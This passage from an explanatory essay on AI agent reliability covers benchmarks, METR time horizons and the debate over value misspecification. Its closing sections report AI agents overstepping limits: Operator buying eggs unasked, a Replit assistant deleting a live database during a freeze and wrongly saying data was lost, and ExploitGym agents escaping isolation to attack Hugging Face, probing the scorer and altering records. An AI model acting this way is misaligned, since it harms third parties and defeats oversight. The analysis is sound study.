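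Although these edits failed, the model might still use the information at another point in the network or in a form that the edits didn't reach. The result is consistent with the car wash research by Li, Krishnan and Padman, in which a similar edit hardly affected this model but had a large effect on Qwen3-14B. Decodable information may therefore influence one model much more than another.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the choice

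In the bandit experiment, a written rationale counts as knowledge. One objection is that the model may make its choice through a process separate from its written reasoning. If so, a mismatch between the rationale and the choice would show only that two processes gave different results, not that the model knew the better choice.

Okcu and colleagues found some support for this. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move at once. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated an explicit decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the later reasoning may therefore have explained or checked a choice the model had already made.

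But the reasoning did affect which move the model chose. The researchers took the beginning of the model's reasoning from one decision and put it after the prompt for another, where the model had made a different move. The model then gave the move from the first decision a probability of about 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made in the second only 13% to 17%. Adding one sentence that said the model's second-choice move was correct often changed its preference. This happened every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference less than 10% of the time.

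The written reasoning influences the model's choice but doesn't fully record how the model made it. The bandit results are consistent with this, because the models explored much more when they wrote out their reasoning but often didn't act on the scores they had just calculated. It is safer to say that Gemma calculated the right scores and failed to act on them than to say that it knew what to do and decided against it.

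The model's preferred move also changed for reasons that its reported beliefs did not explain. Okcu and colleagues asked it about its situation as it reasoned, and found 682 points at which its preferred move changed. At only 14 of these points, at least one of its six answers about the current situation also changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers were right. Better information about the grid would probably not have prevented many of those changes.

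### A key that opens nothing

An agent may also make a wrong move because something merely looks like a goal. Arghal and colleagues tested this by varying whether the agent needed the key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal almost every time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs. In this version, 75% of its bad moves were towards the key.

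In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

Keys in games and stories usually open something, so going to get one is often sensible. The model seems to have applied this everyday knowledge where it didn't apply, much as other models based their answer on the short distance to the car wash. The detour adds a few steps in a grid, but an agent with the same habit might log into an account or download a file just because similar tasks usually require it.

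The model's performance hardly changed when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start with the goal, which suggests it was responding to the task and not to a familiar arrangement of symbols. It chose worse moves when grids were larger or had more walls. These errors may simply reflect limited ability, so counting them doesn't show how strongly the model was pursuing the goal.

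### Stronger models and real work

One could object that these studies use small or old models and toy tasks. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the models that Everitt and colleagues tested have all had successors. GPT-OSS-20B is newer but far smaller than the best commercial models. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to apply to larger models but say this needs testing.

An important advantage of the toy settings is that a researcher can calculate the best button or the shortest route and compare it with what the model did. Measuring goal-directedness in an expense claim, where nobody can calculate the best next click, would require testing skills such as reading receipts, searching email and filling in forms separately, then predicting how well an agent that made full use of them would do. That prediction would be unreliable when a new email can change the task halfway through.

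Evidence about the strongest models is mixed. Arghal and colleagues remark that even leading models did poorly when they could see only part of a grid, and often revisited places unnecessarily. The researchers avoided such grids in their main study because poor memory or poor exploration could be mistaken for weak pursuit of the goal. Schmied and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the leading models of the time barely beat a random opponent at tic-tac-toe.

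GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that poor exploration is not a permanent weakness of language models. The games come without instructions, so a model that stuck with the first action that seemed to work could hardly have done so well. But a model has more reason to explore in a game that clearly requires experimentation than in an office task where it already has a plausible answer.

The tendency of models to act against their own stated conclusions has lasted longer. In SaliTrap, models much stronger than Gemma 2 sometimes recognised that an errand was impossible and went ahead anyway. The comparison isn't exact, because a model that points out a problem and then complies may be deferring to the user, while Gemma had no reason to defer to anyone about a green button.

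The OSWorld 2.0 agents' failure to check their work seems similar to the missing measurements in the block experiment. To tell how much of the failure comes from not using an ability they have, researchers would have to test separately how well the same agents check work when that is their only job.

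## Succeeding repeatedly and over long tasks

A traveller who gets a bad answer from a chat model can ignore it or ask again, but an agent has to continue from the result of its last step. If the rebooking agent cancels the old reservation before booking the new seat, and another passenger takes that seat, it has to find a flight for someone with no ticket, which is harder than its original task.

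Users don't always recognise a bad answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount how a man asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for a family funeral. It told him that he could claim the discount within 90 days of getting his ticket, even after the trip. He paid full fare, and the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him damages. He could have checked the policy before he paid, but he wouldn't have had that chance if an agent had bought the ticket for him.

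### At least once and every time

Researchers score repeated attempts in two ways. The probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, five attempts give a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%.

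The first measure makes sense when someone can pick out the good attempt. A programmer can ask for five versions of a program, run them all against a set of tests, and keep one that passes. WebGPT similarly chose the best of 64 answers. An airline whose agent handles the same request from five customers should look at pass^5, because each customer gets only one attempt.

Real attempts are often not independent in this way, because some tasks may be easy for an agent and others impossible. The table compares two imaginary agents that both succeed in 60% of attempts on average.

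| | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 99% | 8% |

A benchmark that runs each task once would give both agents about the same score. But once a company knows which tasks the consistent agent can't do, it can give them to its staff, whereas the erratic agent might fail at any task. Many models are erratic on at least some questions. For example, 15 models answered the car wash question correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

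### A hundred steps

The same multiplication applies to the steps within one task, as in LeCun's argument about tokens. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing the whole task. This assumes that every step must be right, that errors are equally likely at each step and independent of one another, and that the agent never repairs an error.

The usual reply is to change the last assumption. If e is the chance of an error at each step and the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the probability of completing n steps becomes

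P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its chance of getting through 100 steps with no unrepaired error is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The chance would be the same if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

This calculation generously assumes that every repair is complete and takes no extra work, and that every error is equally easy to repair. Some steps can't be undone, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket. If 5 of the 100 steps can't be undone and the rest are as before, the probability of success falls to 0.999⁹⁵ × 0.99⁵, or about 86%, and those five steps cause roughly a third of the failures. An agent should therefore check most carefully before steps it can't reverse.

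The agent also has to notice its errors. Developers sometimes have a second agent review the work, as in the later tests on the Remote Labor Index. If the first agent makes a mistake 10% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of mistakes, both should fail only 1% of the time. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often mistakes get through. A reviewer that misses the same things as the first agent might catch almost none of its mistakes.

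The figures of 37% and 90% illustrate the two arguments and don't measure any real agent. It is also unclear what counts as a step. Looking up a flight could be one step or a dozen clicks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this problem by measuring a task in the time a person needs for it. He supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, which gives a success rate of

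S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

Ord found that this curve fitted the data fairly well, and took that as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. That doesn't quite follow, because an agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors throughout a task would have the same kind of curve, with a half-life about ten times as long as if it repaired none. The curve's shape shows whether the failure rate changes as tasks get longer, but not how many errors the agent repaired.

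### The same tasks five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University directly tested whether models succeed repeatedly, in a study for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They used 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on 165 tasks, at three levels of difficulty, that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In tau-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds in a database. An earlier study had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the 26 it had verified.

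Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. Any remaining differences between runs came from small technical effects, such as rounding and server load. Agents may be less consistent in ordinary use, where developers often leave some randomness on.

They also repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, changed data formats for the tools, and deliberate tool faults at a rate of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules. They calculated twelve metrics from all of this.

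| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in their results, types of action, order of actions, and cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
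| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious its violations are |

The metric for agreement in results is outcome consistency. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

C = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task scores 0.64, and one that succeeds on half scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, just like one that always succeeds, because this metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. The overall score is the average across tasks. Of the two imaginary agents with 60% accuracy, the consistent one would score 1 and the erratic one 0.04.

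Running each task five times somewhat inflates the score. Five results can't split evenly, so an agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on every attempt would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

### Small gains in reliability

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, including the newest. Agents tended to use the same types of action in each run, but in a different order.

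Most models handled faulty tools well, but many of them did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. This weakness is surprising because people use these models by writing to them in their own words. Newer models generally did slightly better.

Calibration and rule-following clearly improved. Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it claims to be 80% confident. The most recent models also broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

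A user can't tell from calibration alone which results to check. An agent that says it is 70% confident about everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the mistakes. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

The overall score may understate progress. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because Rabanser and colleagues didn't want a good average to hide rare disasters. So the fall in rule violations doesn't raise the score. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so those had little room to rise. The score also drops when an agent reaches the right result by a different route each time, which matters to an auditor but may not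 to a customer.

Outcome consistency has none of these problems, so the lack of progress on it is the most convincing of the negative results. The study also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that a small model fails some hard tasks every time, which the formula counts as perfect consistency.

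The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark and did not test products such as Claude Code or Codex. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a scaffold can matter, so a company's own software might make the same models either more or less reliable.

### Whether capability is enough

Some people would say that reliability doesn't need separate study, because a capable enough model will also be reliable. A model that succeeded every time would be perfectly consistent, and a stated confidence of 100% would always be right.

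In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds for a perfectly accurate model, but answer that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep making harder benchmarks. As long as models make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, and another on different tasks each time. A model can also score well on a benchmark and then do much worse when someone rewords the questions.

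The formula for outcome consistency partly supports the objection. For a given average accuracy, consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. That minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so a highly accurate agent must also be fairly consistent. But 99% accuracy isn't always enough. An airline's agent that handled 1,000 requests a day would still get about ten wrong, and would have only a 37% chance of handling 100 requests without a mistake.

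How much this matters depends on whether anyone checks the work. Programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants despite the assistants' mistakes, partly because they can review the code before using it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful when someone reviews its work but unacceptable when no one does.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR ran each model about eight times on each task and then fitted a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human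 time. This curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β is a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. It may finish such a task much faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work without failing.

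Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the horizon of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 30 seconds. METR (2026), which describes a larger set of tasks, puts the horizon of the first version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
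| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and about every 89 days when measured from 2024. Some of this acceleration may come from a change in the tasks. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered its estimate for GPT-4. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

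The longest horizons are the least certain. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The best models now solve most of the tasks, so few remain that could show their limits. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

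Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early rise in time horizons after GPT-4 fell within this range of 2 to 30 minutes.

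Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few are punishing, meaning that one mistake can ruin the attempt. An agent that sees its code crash can fix it and try again, but one that sends a wrong payment may have no chance to recover. An agent's horizon could therefore be much longer on METR's tasks than on work where a mistake is final.

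Models that could once manage only a few minutes of this kind of work now succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person most of a day. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That may be fair, but it doesn't explain away the improvement.

### Four hours or 27 minutes

Agents have much shorter time horizons when they need to succeed more than half the time. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

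Ord's constant failure rate predicts a smaller difference. Under that model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon:

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

For Claude Opus 4.5, this gives an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289 ≈ 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure. The gap was much smaller for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a measured one of 15. Ord attributed that difference to noise.

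A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a difference as large as Opus's, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. For example, 60% of the tasks at every length might be easy for the agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% might be hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 98% | 54% | 80% |
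| 289 minutes | 83% | 0.1% | 50% |

The averages match the two horizons of Claude Opus 4.5. The hard tasks already pull the average down to 80% at 27 minutes. By 289 minutes the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks but still succeeds on most of the easy ones, which keeps the average at 50%. Neither horizon describes how the agent does on either type of task. The numbers in this mixture were invented to fit the horizons, so they show only that a mixture could explain the gap. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

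He gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him. Hamilton used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the overall rate of failure and k sets how the rate changes during a task. (This k is not the number of attempts.) If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

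Ord's first essay understates the human advantage because of an error. People succeeded on about half of the tasks at 1.5 hours and on more than 20% at 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but his own rule that doubling the length squares the success rate gives about 0.4%.

With a k of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. This is closer to the estimated 27 minutes than Ord's original prediction was, but still too high. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, more like a person's, which would have closed the gap. But Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus was close to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy. METR's confidence interval for the 289-minute figure ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Fithian's result is another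 reason for caution, because it suggests that task length hardly affects difficulty in the range that includes 27 minutes. A small change in the success rate there could therefore move the 80% horizon a long way.

A falling failure rate could also come from a real change during a task. For instance, an agent might be most likely to fail at the start, by misunderstanding what the user wants, and be fairly safe once it has found an approach that works. Average success rates can't distinguish this from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, but the remedies differ. If early misunderstandings are the problem, the user should check the agent's approach before it gets far. If some tasks are harder for the agent than others, she needs to know which ones before she hands them over.

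The data are even less informative about very high reliability. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the results about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain" and thinks much useful work requires at least this level of reliability.

### Horizons on real research

METR tried to make its tests harder and more realistic in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's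 staff, who considered none of them useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI has published figures on its own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months but was still below 50% in October. Eight months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is rough because the models differ and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times. But a gap like this is to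 be expected because, as Lee points out, METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while tasks at work often depend on other people and may have goals that change along the way.

In OpenAI's figures, success fell more slowly with task length than it would at a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI reports 35%. For the March figures, the same calculation gives 5%, and OpenAI reports 13%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this slower decline.

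OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required writing code for running finished models. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, which could explain some of the difference. But a manager at OpenAI who knew only that a task would take a person three hours would still have little idea whether an agent could do it.

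## Knowing what people want and staying within it

An agent can complete its task and still do something its user would never have allowed. The rebooking agent might get the traveller to Lisbon on time by paying with a company card she keeps for work. A test that only checks whether she has a seat would count this as a success. People who worried about powerful AI long before ChatGPT were worried about this kind of success.

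### The literal wish

A well-known version of the worry is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever its user specifies more likely to happen. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so he shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour outcomes x with a high value of

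U(x) = distance between the mother and the centre of the building

The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. This scores very well, because nothing in U requires her to be alive. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He can keep adding exceptions, but he can't foresee every way the device might satisfy the formula. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

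Many readers concluded from stories like this that a machine would follow orders literally because it lacked the common sense to know what people meant. A human rescuer never considers blowing up the building, so nobody thinks to forbid it.

MIRI's researchers say they were making a different point. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares wrote that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", and that its program might not match people's intentions well. The machine could know exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue what they wrote. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says his story is about how complicated human values are, and therefore how much a designer would have to get an AI to want. He says it is obviously false that he ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting those values.

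Chat models changed the discussion. If you ask one how to get someone out of a burning building, it talks about the fire service and safe exits, without needing to be warned against explosives. If you ask whether a rebooking agent may use the company card, it will usually say the agent should check first. The car wash question shows that models still miss unstated requirements, but the best ones did about as well as people on the paired everyday questions of CORE-100.

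### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this was progress on a problem that MIRI had considered hard. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. MIRI's researchers thought that two things would be difficult. One was to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the other was to make an AI pursue what that function recommends.
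2. GPT-4 can already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, in a form that people can read and use, and it generally does what its users mean.
3. So the first task is easier than MIRI expected, and making AI safe is probably somewhat easier too.

Barnett argued that people can access GPT-4's judgements about human values. A machine might understand those values but conceal or lie about what it understands, whereas a programmer can ask a chat model whether an outcome is acceptable and build the answer into other software. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

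Barnett's evidence for the first premise includes a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is supposed to fill a cauldron but floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" fictional picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like the broom's.

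A year later, Barnett admitted that he had worded the essay carelessly and gave a simpler version of its argument. He said that around 2015 many people working on AI safety expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This version is about what models do, so evidence from agents tests it more directly than evidence from conversations.

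### The replies

The replies draw on a view that Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had set out in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. They can be put as an argument too:

1. An AI clever enough to be dangerous would learn what people want in any case, because it needs accurate beliefs about people to get things done.
2. What it does depends on what its designers or its training have made it pursue, and knowing what people want doesn't change that.
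3. So a model that describes human values well has solved the easier part, and its answers say little about the harder part.

A wrong aim can be harder to notice than a false belief. An agent with false beliefs about airlines will fail to book flights, and training can correct it. But if its beliefs are accurate and its aim is wrong, it may still book flights very efficiently, so its success doesn't expose the error. Bensinger added that programmers have to choose an AI's first goal before they completely understand human values, and that their mistakes go on shaping the AI's actions even after it understands those values better than they do.

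Barnett reads Bensinger's 2013 essay as partly supporting his own side. The essay's genie disregards what the programmers intended because it follows their written objective too exactly, which makes writing the objective sound like a large part of the problem. That reading seems fair, but it doesn't answer the second premise of the replies.

Some of the dispute is about what MIRI's researchers believed ten years earlier, which matters little for building agents. It is more useful to ask what developers can do with a model's readable judgements about right and wrong. Access to sensible human advice never made machines safe, but a model can judge thousands of actions an hour, so developers can have one check each step an agent proposes.

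The experiments on knowing and doing slightly support the second premise of the replies. Gemma 2 calculated which button had the highest score but usually pressed a different one. However, it only lost points in a game, and nobody had forbidden it to press the green button. Incidents with real agents are messier, but they involve limits that somebody had set. Each incident is easier to understand if we separate what people told the agent, what its messages show it understood, and what it did.

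### Eggs and a deleted database

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking him. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before a purchase.

Operator may have mistaken the request to find eggs for a request to buy them, which would be a failure of common sense, or it may have recognised that a purchase needed approval and gone ahead anyway. The first explanation fits the old worry about misunderstood orders better than it fits Bensinger's worry. In either case, the confirmation rule should have prevented the purchase, and it didn't.

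The instruction was much clearer in July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI assistant from Replit, a company that provides tools for writing and running software. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the assistant not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin confronted it, the assistant acknowledged the freeze, said it had panicked, and told him the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it.

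The assistant's confession doesn't prove that it knew the rule when it broke it. A chat model asked to explain a disaster writes a plausible explanation from the conversation, and "I panicked" is what a person might say. The confession does show that the model could connect the instruction with the deletion once somebody asked, much as models could explain the car wash after they had recommended walking, but the instruction may have played no part in the decision. Replit responded partly by separating live databases from the ones used in development, which protects the data whether or not the assistant follows a freeze.

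### Seven hundred agents

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not plan to release. Each agent had to break into practice software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

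They did not stay isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July.

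METR read the agents' written reasoning and found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Before that, Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents hadn't known they were hacking and may not have regarded their search for answers as cheating.

The agents' conduct suggests that they had some grasp of which route the test's designers wanted. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back from using this method because they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag and disqualify them. They also steered newcomers away from seeing their own flags and looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. It is less clear that every agent considered Hugging Face's interests, though at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

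OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online, while METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. If METR is right, much of the effort was unnecessary even for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had never added the check the agents feared, so the flags they already had would have been accepted.

METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model makes a choice, but it is much better evidence than a confession after the fact, because the agents being studied wrote it while they were deciding.

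The incident is strong evidence for the second premise of the replies. The agents could tell what was and wasn't part of their task, and hundreds of them went outside it. The incident is also evidence against Barnett's simpler claim that models usually act as people intend, at least under these conditions.

Other results from the investigation support Barnett's view. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model in ChatGPT's normal scaffold, with OpenAI's standing written instructions, could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both safeguards depend on software that can interpret ordinary descriptions of what is acceptable, which is close to the use Barnett had in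 mind.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and "could" suggests that the hundredfold drop is the best case. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions the reviewer would have stopped. Agents that were already trying to fool one automated judge might try to fool another. A readable judgement of right and wrong seems useful for safety, but only when it can stop an action.

### When a task can't be done

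Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had something in common, which was that nobody could have completed their tasks as set. The weakness they had to use did not actually allow a break-in. The makers of ExploitGym had not intended this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about

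(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up on the board as one from the rest. Some unsolved tasks may be very hard and not impossible, but the difference is too large to leave much doubt that being stuck contributed to the misconduct.

The agents kept going even after recognising that a task was impossible. In one message that METR reproduces, an agent calls its task impossible and then asks another agent to share research that might help. An employee would normally tell the manager that the job couldn't be done.

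Goal-directedness is usually good in an agent, but it can become a problem when the agent can't reach its goal by permitted means. Suppose each new approach to a blocked task has a 1% chance of going beyond what the agent may do. As with pass@k, the chance that at least one approach does so grows with the number tried, to about 10% after 10 and 63% after 100. An agent that gives up early breaks fewer rules simply because it tries fewer things. These numbers are invented and real attempts aren't independent, but OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer. Greater ability adds to the danger, since a weak agent that tries to break into another company's systems will probably fail.

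Training can strengthen the habit. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of the machine and set the time directly, and the training program rewarded the result. Because the reward applied to the whole attempt, it also reinforced the step nobody had wanted. OpenAI found that this sort of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

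More goal-directedness should make an agent safer if training rewards everything the user wants, because an agent fully devoted to its user's wishes would also respect the limits. In these examples, training rewarded a score that left out the limits, so Yudkowsky's problem with U recurs in the score. The model may understand the instructions perfectly well, but the formula that shapes its behaviour is still incomplete.

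Persistence doesn't always lead to trouble. An agent can spend hours looking for flights without using the company card. A developer can also reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible, and can stop them when they try to use a tool without permission. These measures make an agent somewhat less likely to finish, which is a drawback when it could properly have got around the obstacle.

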